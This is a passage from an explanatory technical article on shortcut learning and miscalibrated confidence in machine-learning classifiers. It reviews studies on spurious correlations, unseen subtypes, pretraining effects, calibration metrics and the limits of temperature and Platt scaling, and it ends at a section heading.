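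All the models scored close to chance (AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57) on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Those statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the training articles, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure.

Collecting more data can introduce the same kind of shortcut. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find suspicious breast X-rays from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. Only 149 of the programme's 5,997 cases had a suspicious finding, so they added positive cases from two public collections, CMMD (digital images from China) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned film). All the negative cases and all the test images still came from the Canadian programme.

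| Positives used in training | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme only | 0.737 | 66% | 34% |
| With CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 37% |
| With CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 34% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% | 34% |

The extra data made the classifier worse in every case. At a fixed threshold, it missed more suspicious images, while the false positive rate barely changed. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to recognise where an image came from. Origin predicted the label in training because every outside image was positive, but it does not help separate one Canadian image from another.

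To check whether this was possible, they used the same pretrained network to identify the source of each image. It was almost perfect (AUROC 0.9998), even though all images had gone through identical preprocessing. The network's features therefore contained the source information, but the cancer classifier may not have used it. The training procedure may also have contributed. Every training batch contained exactly 20 positives, so the outside cases would have displaced most of the Canadian ones, which they far outnumbered. The study trained only a final layer, so retraining the whole network might give a different result.

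### Why training favours shortcuts

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, that increasing a network's size can worsen its performance on the exceptions to a shortcut, even though large networks can fit almost any training set and so could learn both the shortcut and its exceptions. They compared small networks with overparameterised ones, which have more than enough capacity to fit every training example. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The researchers gave rare groups such as blond men extra weight in training and recorded the error rate for the group on which each network did worst.

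That error rate was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones, even though the larger networks made fewer errors on average and none on the training data. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a small network can fit the blond men only by learning about hair, while a large one can use gender for most people and memorise the few exceptions, which does not help it with new photographs of blond men. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse when the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the shortcut feature.

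Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out when a shortcut takes over. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones. Their model is a two-layer network whose inputs each contain a core feature, which defines the category, and a shortcut feature. Early in training, the effect of each feature on the output grows roughly in proportion to these quantities:

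core feature: N × v²

shortcut feature: (A − B) × s²

N is the number of training examples in the category. Of these, A have the shortcut, and B examples from the other category also have it. The core feature has strength v and the shortcut feature has strength s.

Suppose a network must separate 100 waterbirds from 100 landbirds, and 95 of the waterbirds but 5 of the landbirds appear in front of water. Then N is 100 and A − B is 95 − 5 = 90. If the background is twice as strong a signal as the bird's shape, the background's effect grows 3.6 times as fast as the shape's. If water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, A − B is zero and the background has no effect at this stage.

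The core feature does not necessarily catch up with the shortcut. Yang and colleagues show that, a little later in training, the core feature's contribution for typical examples is at most about 1.4 times R_s/R_c, apart from small correction terms, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut and the core feature. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should reach 1. This can happen even when the core feature predicts the category better. The result covers only the early part of training.

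More recently, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised exceptions inside a network trained on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds.

| Bird and background | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97% | 97% |
| Waterbird on water | 98% | 96% |
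| Landbird on water | 48% | 36% |
| Waterbird on land | 70% | 57% |

In experiments by You and colleagues, switching off up to three of the network's channels (groups of connections that respond to one pattern) changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the unusual combinations, but by about 2 points at most on the usual ones. This supports the idea that a few parts of the network store many of the exceptions. Memorisation is only part of the explanation, however, because the network already misclassified 52% of the landbirds on water in training.

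### Changing the training data

The two-feature example suggests adding labelled examples of the confusable category. *Aligning by Misaligning* (2025) tested a version of this on a model that matches images with captions. It trained the model on wrong captions that closely resembled the right ones and made them progressively harder to tell apart. The false positive rate, defined as the share of wrong captions that the model ranked above the right one, fell by about 75%, and the right caption appeared among the top ten more often. Because this rate measures ranking, a detector with a fixed threshold might gain more or less.

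Artificial examples are not always a good substitute for real confusable ones, which may be scarce. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) studied text search, where a model learns to match queries with relevant documents. The artificial negatives (documents that should not match the query) resembled the queries more closely than real negatives did, which should have made them harder to reject. However, many of them formed clusters separate from the real documents. The model soon learned to reject the artificial negatives, and they then contributed very little to training. The real negatives remained hard throughout. The artificial documents probably shared some feature that identified them as artificial, which would have given the model a new shortcut for rejecting them.

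Removing a category that a detector often reports falsely may just shift those errors to other categories. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) describes a detector that draws boxes around signs of disease on grapevines. On photographs of other plant species, it drew 9,176 false boxes, including 5,379 for mosaic virus disease, which also had the coarsest boxes in the training data. After retraining without that disease, the detector still drew 7,056 false boxes, because it labeled many of them as other diseases instead. Retraining with smaller boxes in the training images reduced the total to 5,971, so correcting the annotations helped more than removing the disease.

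Group-balanced training makes each combination of category and shortcut count equally, for example by using as many waterbirds on land as on water. Sagawa and colleagues found that giving the rare groups extra weight did not work for the large networks they tested, but discarding examples from the common groups did. With less than 5% of the training data, a large model did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group. The drawbacks are that this discards most of the data and that someone must first identify and label the shortcut. Balancing is also impossible when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the 1,152 chest X-rays.

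Yang and colleagues' method needs no group labels because the shortcut influences the network's output early in training. It clusters examples by their output in the first few rounds and then samples more often from the small clusters. They report accuracy in the worst group up to 21.1% higher than with earlier methods. A person can also mark the relevant part of each image. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a classifier whose training images included marks on the edge of the collapsed lung. Its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.778 for established classifiers, and drains and other chest tubes biased it less. It also had a different architecture and different training images, so the marks may account for only part of the gain.

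Training on more sources helps only if the shortcut behaves differently in some of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use γ for how much the average shortcut features differ between sources when the stable features are the same. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. In one version of their model, the number of examples required from each source is proportional to:

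k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

The data have d dimensions, k of which are stable, and come from E sources. Doubling the number of sources halves the requirement, and doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. The formula holds for a simplified linear model in which every shortcut varies between sources. Zhou and colleagues also show, under an unproven assumption, that in some cases no fast algorithm can find the stable features even with enough data.

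For the ecologists, then, recordings from one site with many similar birds could be more useful than recordings from ten sites with none. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose a way to find such sites before anyone labels the clips. They average the classifier's uncertainty over each source, such as a region or a camera, and request labels for data from the sources with the highest averages. They report better accuracy in the worst group than with ordinary active learning. Developers of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, can similarly vary the style of their training texts.

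Varied examples may even help with shortcuts that were not in the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 kinds of misleading association, collected from questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one, GPT-4o described a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The researchers retrained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of these associations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the others rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on the original images, and to 78.4% after training on synthetic images with the same associations as the originals.

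That test covered only about 25 kinds of association, and overall performance fell by about 14%. The researchers take the results as a sign that the model learned to consider the whole scene and had previously relied on shortcuts for some of its correct answers. The model may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because the association in these training images always pointed to a wrong answer. Avoiding it would raise the model's score on misleading images and lower it on ordinary ones.

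## Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

Shortcuts and missing negatives explain why a classifier puts an input in the wrong category, but whether its confidence is 98% or 55% depends on the formula that produces the score and on how training sets the numbers that go into it.

### From logits to confidence scores

A classifier with K categories computes a logit for each one. Most such classifiers then use the softmax function to turn the logits z₁ to z_K into scores:

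score for category k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax scores across the known categories always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for anything else. The two-feature detector instead uses the sigmoid function, which converts each logit separately, so every category can have a low score at once.

Suppose a classifier knows three bird species and receives two clips (the logits are invented).

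| | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, logit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Clip 1, softmax score | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Clip 1, sigmoid score | 99.3% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Clip 2, logit | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Clip 2, softmax score | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Clip 2, sigmoid score | 26.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The second clip could be of a frog that matches none of the species well. Softmax still gives species A 97.6%, because it uses only the differences between logits, which are the same for both clips. With sigmoid scores, a 50% threshold would reject the second clip.

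Sigmoid scores do not measure how familiar an input is either. In the two-feature detector, the logit is proportional to the distance from the boundary between the categories, and an input can be far from both that boundary and every training example. A sound with pitch 6 and rhythm −2 is unlike anything in the training data, but it gets a logit of 8 and a confidence of 99.97%, higher than a real target gets.

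### Why training keeps raising confidence

Most classifiers train by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The loss on each training example is −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct category. It is 0.69 when p is 50% and about 0.007 when p is 99.3%, and it reaches zero only when p is exactly 100%, which no finite logit can produce. Even after the classifier classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 still lowers the loss, so training keeps enlarging them.

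The next table shows how increasing the scale c affects the two-feature detector. The last column is for a sound just on the target's side of the boundary, with pitch 0.5 and rhythm 0.5.

| Scale c | Loss per training example | Target | Similar species | Sound near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 99.97% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 98% |

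The boundary doesn't move, so the detector's answers don't change. The training loss was already tiny and barely falls, but even the sound near the boundary ends up with a score of 98%. The mistake doesn't affect the training loss unless the training data includes a labelled clip of the similar species. Such a clip would stop c from growing, because its loss would rise from about 4 to 16 as c went from 0.5 to 2.

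In practice, the growth is limited because developers eventually stop training, and many penalise large weights. Label smoothing also limits it by replacing the goal of 100% for the correct category with a slightly lower one. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used a smoothing strength of 5%. With two categories, the goal becomes 97.5%, and the loss is lowest at a logit of about 3.7. The two-feature detector would then give the similar species about 95%, lower than before but still close to the target's score.

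Roschewitz and colleagues measured the effect with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions halved this error on two image collections whose test images showed subtypes absent from training. Neither technique was as consistent on its own.

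Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked how calibration changed during training. Their ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had its lowest calibration error on small photographs after about 60 rounds. By round 200 it was slightly more accurate but considerably worse calibrated. The network had low confidence on some images early on, but it ended up nearly as confident on them as on the others. The same pattern appeared in a newer image network and in Llama3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

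Xie and colleagues then trained the network to stay close to its own early predictions and features. Calibration error on ordinary test photographs fell from 3.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. Much of the late rise in confidence was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, at least on inputs like the training images.

### Inputs far from the training data

In theory, confidence can approach 100% on inputs that resemble no training example at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits follow a linear formula:

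f(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a table of weights with one row per category, and a is a list of constants.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories have identical rows in V, one logit's lead keeps growing for almost every starting input, and its softmax score approaches 100%. With two categories and a lead that grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as a common recalibration method does, only raises the α needed to reach the same confidence.

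Some classifiers become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that the scores of a radial basis function network, which depend on the distance to each training example, approach 1/K for each of the K categories as an input moves away from the data. For ordinary networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class, which in a ReLU network comes to dominate the original classes far from the data.

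The ReLU result holds only for inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. A network can also give low scores to real unfamiliar inputs, as the one trained on Puerto Rican calls did with the Zimbabwean recordings.

Confusable inputs are different because they lie near the training data. In the two-feature example, the similar species is 2 units from the target and 6 from the other sounds. A radial basis function network would probably treat it much like the target, and an extra class designed for distant inputs might not detect it. The similar species is as far from the target as the other sounds are when distance is measured by rhythm alone. Distance therefore helps only if it is measured in features that separate the two categories, and the classifier may have learned little about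 those features in training.

### A study of unseen subtypes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured confidence on new inputs of this nearby kind. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some subtypes of each, then tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. A dog of an unseen breed should still be labelled "dog". The bird detector's "not the target" is also a broad category, and the similar species is a subtype missing from its training data.

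The study used five image collections and five network designs: AlexNet (from 2012), ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. The table gives the range across networks for each collection, in percentage points. Only AlexNet and ResNet-18 ran on CIFAR-100, which has very small images.

| Collection | Broad categories | Subtypes seen / unseen | Loss of accuracy | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
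| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 / 40 | 34.8–39.9 | 7.2–12.4 |
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 / 3,872 | 29.4–34.0 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 / 34 | 28.7–37.2 | 7.3–9.8 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 / 52 | 32.9–38.6 | 8.5–16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 / 3,427 | 7.4–12.8 | 2.0–4.3 |

On the first four collections, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points and confidence by only 7 to 16. ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 is typical. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%. Its calibration error rose from 2.5 points on seen subtypes to 21.7 on unseen ones. The drops were smaller on iNaturalist, where the categories are biological orders and the networks trained on an average of 137 species from each.

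Confidence also became worse at ranking predictions. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.78. Su and colleagues also repeated the procedure Bungert and colleagues used on skin lesions, which removes the least confident cases first. The average error rate on the remaining cases rose from 1.1% to 19.6%, so a user who accepted only high-confidence answers would accept many more mistakes.

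The results behind these averages differ greatly between categories. On unseen subtypes, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 96% of dogs but only 5% of big cats, and its calibration error on the big cats was 81 points. It may have mistaken them for ordinary cats, since "cat" was another of the 25 categories.

### Comparison with damaged images

A network's confidence might barely fall under any shift that lowers its accuracy. To test this, Su and colleagues corrupted the images of seen subtypes in 15 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five strengths each. For each type of corruption, they estimated the strength at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes, then compared how much its confidence fell in the two cases. They excluded corruptions that could not produce a matching loss of accuracy and averaged the results for the rest.

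| Collection | Loss of confidence, unseen subtypes | Loss of confidence, corrupted images | Kinds of corruption compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 14 |
| Living-17 | 8.9 | 19.0 | 11 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 11 |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 | 8.3 | 3 |

When accuracy fell by the same amount, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, while unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. The difference appeared in all four collections, but the iNaturalist figure comes from only three kinds of corruption, and the comparison covers a single network design.

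Corrupting the images also made the network overconfident. On ImageNet-25, it lowered accuracy by about 30 points but confidence by less than 19. Users who test a classifier on blurred or noisy copies of their images would find some overconfidence, but could underestimate how overconfident the classifier will be on a new subtype.

### Recalibration and novelty scores

Su and colleagues next tried to correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. This reduced ResNet-50's calibration error on seen subtypes to between 1.4 and 2.2 points, but the error on unseen subtypes remained much higher.

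| Collection | Unseen subtypes, before | Unseen subtypes, after | Seen subtypes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 1.6 |
| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

A more flexible method, which adjusts each category separately, did slightly better on unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25 but worse in the other three collections. Both methods were fitted only on images of seen subtypes. When Su and colleagues instead chose the temperature using labelled images of unseen subtypes, the error on unseen subtypes fell to between 2 and 5 points, but the error on seen subtypes rose to about 10, so no single temperature suited both groups. Temperature scaling also could not restore the lost AUROC in these tests, because it did not change the order of the scores.

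A user could apply different temperatures if some score revealed which images showed new subtypes. Su and colleagues tested three:

- The highest softmax score.
- The energy score, which combines all the logits and, unlike softmax, changes when they all rise or fall together.
- The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the centre of the nearest known category, allowing for how those features normally vary.

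The first two reached AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, and 0.56 on iNaturalist. At a cutoff that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes, the highest softmax score flagged only 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes on the first three datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist. The energy score would separate the two clips in the softmax example, but it did no better than softmax on these datasets. The information that softmax discards is therefore not the main reason these new subtypes were hard to detect.

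The distance score was slightly worse than chance, at 0.45 to 0.47. In the networks' features, unseen subtypes were if anything a little closer to the known categories than seen subtypes. Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels alone pulls all the subtypes of a category together, and that the networks place new subtypes there too. This supports treating confusable inputs separately from distant ones.

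### Number of subtypes and the proposed mechanism

The best predictor of overconfidence was the number of subtypes a category had in training. On ImageNet-25, where this number ranged from 1 for fungus to 117 for dog, the network was less overconfident on unseen subtypes of categories with more seen subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). The relationship held after Su and colleagues accounted for the network's accuracy on each category's seen subtypes.

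They also directly varied the number of training subtypes per category, while keeping the number of images per category fixed. As the number of subtypes rose from one to four, the gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points, and accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26% to 46%. Average confidence on unseen subtypes, inferred from the published figures, also rose from about 59% to 72%, so the extra variety helped mainly by preventing errors and did not make the network more cautious. For the ecologists, this suggests that 1,000 negative clips from many species would be more useful than 1,000 from one.

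Su and colleagues cite a possible mechanism from a theory by Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, in which groups that are rare in the training data receive inflated training logits, and they regard unseen subtypes as the extreme case. But a subtype absent from training has no training logits to inflate. The theory might still apply indirectly, through categories with few examples, but overconfidence also changed in the experiment that varied the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed. A simpler explanation is that the network learns features common to the few subtypes it trains on, and some images from other categories share those features. The distance scores fit this explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

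### What pretraining changes

Nearly all these networks started from random weights. Developers now more often start from a pretrained network, which has learned general features from a large dataset. In one control experiment on ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues kept the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new final layer.

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on unseen subtypes | 30.3 | 28.0 |
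| Loss of confidence on unseen subtypes | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Increase in calibration error | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| AUROC of the distance score | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Pretraining removed about a third of the increase in calibration error and made unseen subtypes much easier to detect. It also nearly removed the difference in confidence loss between unseen subtypes and corrupted images. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network lost 0.52 points of confidence on unseen subtypes and 0.56 on corrupted images. The greater loss of confidence under corruption may therefore be specific to networks trained from scratch.

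The improvement probably came more from the broader pretraining data than from fine labels, although no experiment varied the two separately on the same collection. Fine labels might explain the improvement because the pretrained network had learned to distinguish 1,000 fine categories. But when networks in a separate test on three other collections were first trained from scratch on the seen subtypes, the calibration gap changed by less than 6 points and sometimes widened.

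Su and colleagues did not test language models or foundation models, which are large models pretrained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Other studies cover some of these models, mostly under different kinds of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, some from scratch and some from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The foundation models were better calibrated, both on images like the training images and under shift. After a further test, Roschewitz and colleagues attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size.

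The tasks included Living-17 and Entity-30, which both hold back subtypes. But DINOv2 and CLIP had already trained on enormous image collections that probably included many of the held-back animals and objects, so part of their advantage may be that these subtypes weren't really new to them. If so, a pretrained bird classifier would do better on the similar species mainly when its pretraining data contained that species or others like it.

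In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found a different reason for good calibration under shift. They compared three newer image models with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary test photographs. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way, their calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

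Confidence rose relative to accuracy in the newer models, as it did in the older ones. But the newer models started with confidence below their accuracy, so the same rise brought the two closer together. Recalibrating such a model on source data removes this margin. For example, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 3.4 points under the strongest image corruption. The margin may also be specific to ordinary photographs. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images of skin lesions, calibration error rose with the error rate again.

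Specialised pretraining can make the problem worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean satellite images. In two collections where every model received the same colour images, severe simulated cloud raised the average calibration error to 44 points for the specialised models and 25 for the others. The specialised models' internal features changed less under corruption, but lost as much of the information needed for the task.

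Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data. The change roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Xie and colleagues provide some evidence from language models. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column below is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error, which equals the average confidence if all the error comes from overconfidence.

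| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5 | 99% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 6.7 | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 18.3 | 98% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 25.4 | 97% |

Accuracy was about 21 points lower on CommonsenseQA than on ARC-Easy, but the implied confidence was only about 2 points lower. Keeping the model close to its early predictions and features reduced the calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 12.5 points, still far above the 1.7 points with the same method on ARC-Easy. These question sets differ in difficulty and subject, and none isolates a confusable category. Still, the result shows that extensive pretraining on text did not keep this model's confidence in line with its accuracy after fine-tuning.

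## What calibration tests reveal and what they hide

Su and colleagues could measure overconfidence on unseen subtypes because they had labels for them. Developers usually have labels only for the source setting. A classifier can pass a calibration test there and still be badly overconfident elsewhere, because the test averages over many different inputs.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

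To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort labelled predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few predictions.

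The expected calibration error (ECE), already used above, reduces the diagram to one number. For n predictions in M bins, where bin m holds nₘ predictions with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues also report a signed version, average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident classifier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap in any bin.

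Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose half the predictions have 82% confidence and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have 88% confidence and are right 98% of the time. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises ECE to 10 percentage points.

Very small bins inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). If each bin holds one prediction with a confidence of about 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 20 points when the prediction is right and about 80 when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier would then have an ECE of about 32 points.

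### Brier score and log loss

A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. If 5% of clips contain the target, a detector that scores every clip at 5% has an ECE of zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which covers language models that grade answers, mainly uses the Brier score and log loss for this reason.

For two categories, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the test examples, where p is the score for the target and y is 1 for targets and 0 for other inputs. With more categories, researchers usually add up the squared differences for all categories. Log loss, the cross-entropy loss used in training, is the average of −ln(p) over the test examples, where p is now the score for the correct category.

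Both are proper scores, which means that a classifier gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. If the true probability is q and the classifier gives p, its expected Brier score is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q. The detector that always answers 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475, while a perfect detector would have zero.

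Log loss penalises extreme confidence in a wrong prediction more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction made with 98.2% confidence adds 0.96 to the summed Brier score and 4 to the summed log loss. At 99.97% confidence, it adds about 1 and 8 respectively.

### How pooling hides a weak group

Suppose a classifier makes all its predictions with 80% confidence. Half of its inputs come from group A, where it is right 95% of the time, and half from group B, where it is right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%, so pooled calibration is perfect. The next table shows what happens when group B becomes more common and accuracy within each group stays the same.

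| Share of inputs from group B | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 70% | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 90% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |

Neither more test data from the source setting nor finer bins would reveal the problem, because every prediction has the same confidence. The Brier score on the original mix is 0.16, exactly what calibrated predictions at 80% should get. A classifier that gave 95% to group A and 65% to group B would score about 0.14, but developers would notice the difference only if they had such a classifier to compare against.

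The bird detector can fail in the same way. If it gives every report 90% confidence, its reports are well calibrated at the first site, where precision is 90%. At the second site, precision is 28%, so its reports there are overconfident by 62 percentage points.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

The two standard methods of recalibration leave the trained classifier unchanged and adjust only its scores. Platt scaling, for a detector with two categories, works as follows:

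1. Run the finished detector on labelled validation examples that it did not train on, and record their logits.
2. Choose the numbers a and b that minimise log loss on those examples in the formula confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × logit + b))).
3. Use the same a and b for every new input.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single chosen number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

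Temperature scaling can correct a classifier that is overconfident or underconfident by a similar factor on all inputs. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores towards one category. For example, if the target's share of inputs falls from 50% to 10% in a pure label shift, correcting a detector that was well calibrated before the shift means subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from every logit.

Neither method can separate the similar species from the target in the two-feature detector. The table includes a faint target song with a logit of 3.

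| Sound | Logit | Original confidence | T = 2 | T = 4 | Platt, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear target | 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Similar species | 4 | 98.2% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Faint target | 3 | 95.3% | 82% | 68% | 62% |

The similar species scores higher than the faint target in every column. An increasing function preserves order, so no increasing rescaling can move a confident error below a correct prediction that started with a lower score. Any threshold that accepts the faint target also accepts the similar species. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores, can make the two scores equal but cannot reverse their order.

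With three or more categories, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Before scaling, an input with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a top score of 79%, and one with logits 4, 2.9 and −10 has 75%. At T = 4, the scores are 45% and 56%. But the change depends only on the logits, and nothing in the method makes correct predictions more likely to move up the ranking.

Temperature scaling often works very well on inputs like the validation data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, it reduced the ECE of a network that sorted images into 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of categories, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small validation set. The training, validation and test images all came from the same distribution.

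### Recalibration under shift

Lehmann and colleagues tested temperature scaling without that condition. They fitted each image model's temperature on 400 clean satellite images, then added simulated cloud to the test images. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE of the specialised models (40.0 points before and 40.3 after) and slightly raised that of the models pretrained on ordinary photographs, from 24.1 to 25.1.

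Good calibration on clean images didn't help in choosing a model either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked all 16 models by calibration on clean images and again on cloudy ones, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.07. An estimate from 16 models is imprecise, but the rankings also agreed less under simulated sensor noise and motion blur.

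*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles of separately trained classifiers stayed calibrated under shift, while recalibration was not enough. Ensembles helped less in the satellite tests. For the specialised model Prithvi, they lowered ECE by 2.6 points at the third cloud level but raised it by 2.7 at the fifth. One likely reason is that the five members differed only in their final layer, so they shared any feature that cloud had distorted.

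Some methods stay better calibrated under shift. Xie and colleagues report that their training method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of image corruption. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method for language models that does not need labelled answers. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the method's ECE averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. A variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when the type of maths problem changed. None of these tests isolates a confusable category.

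Labels can also hide uncertainty. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used sentence pairs judged by 100 people, who often disagreed considerably. For the language model BERT-large on one set of pairs, the Brier score against the full range of human answers was 0.318 when the temperature was fitted to single labels and 0.265 when it was fitted to the human answers. Part of this gap may reflect a shift in the examples, because the test pairs were unusually ambiguous. Ecologists could face the same problem with faint clips on which experts disagree.

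### Calibration for each class

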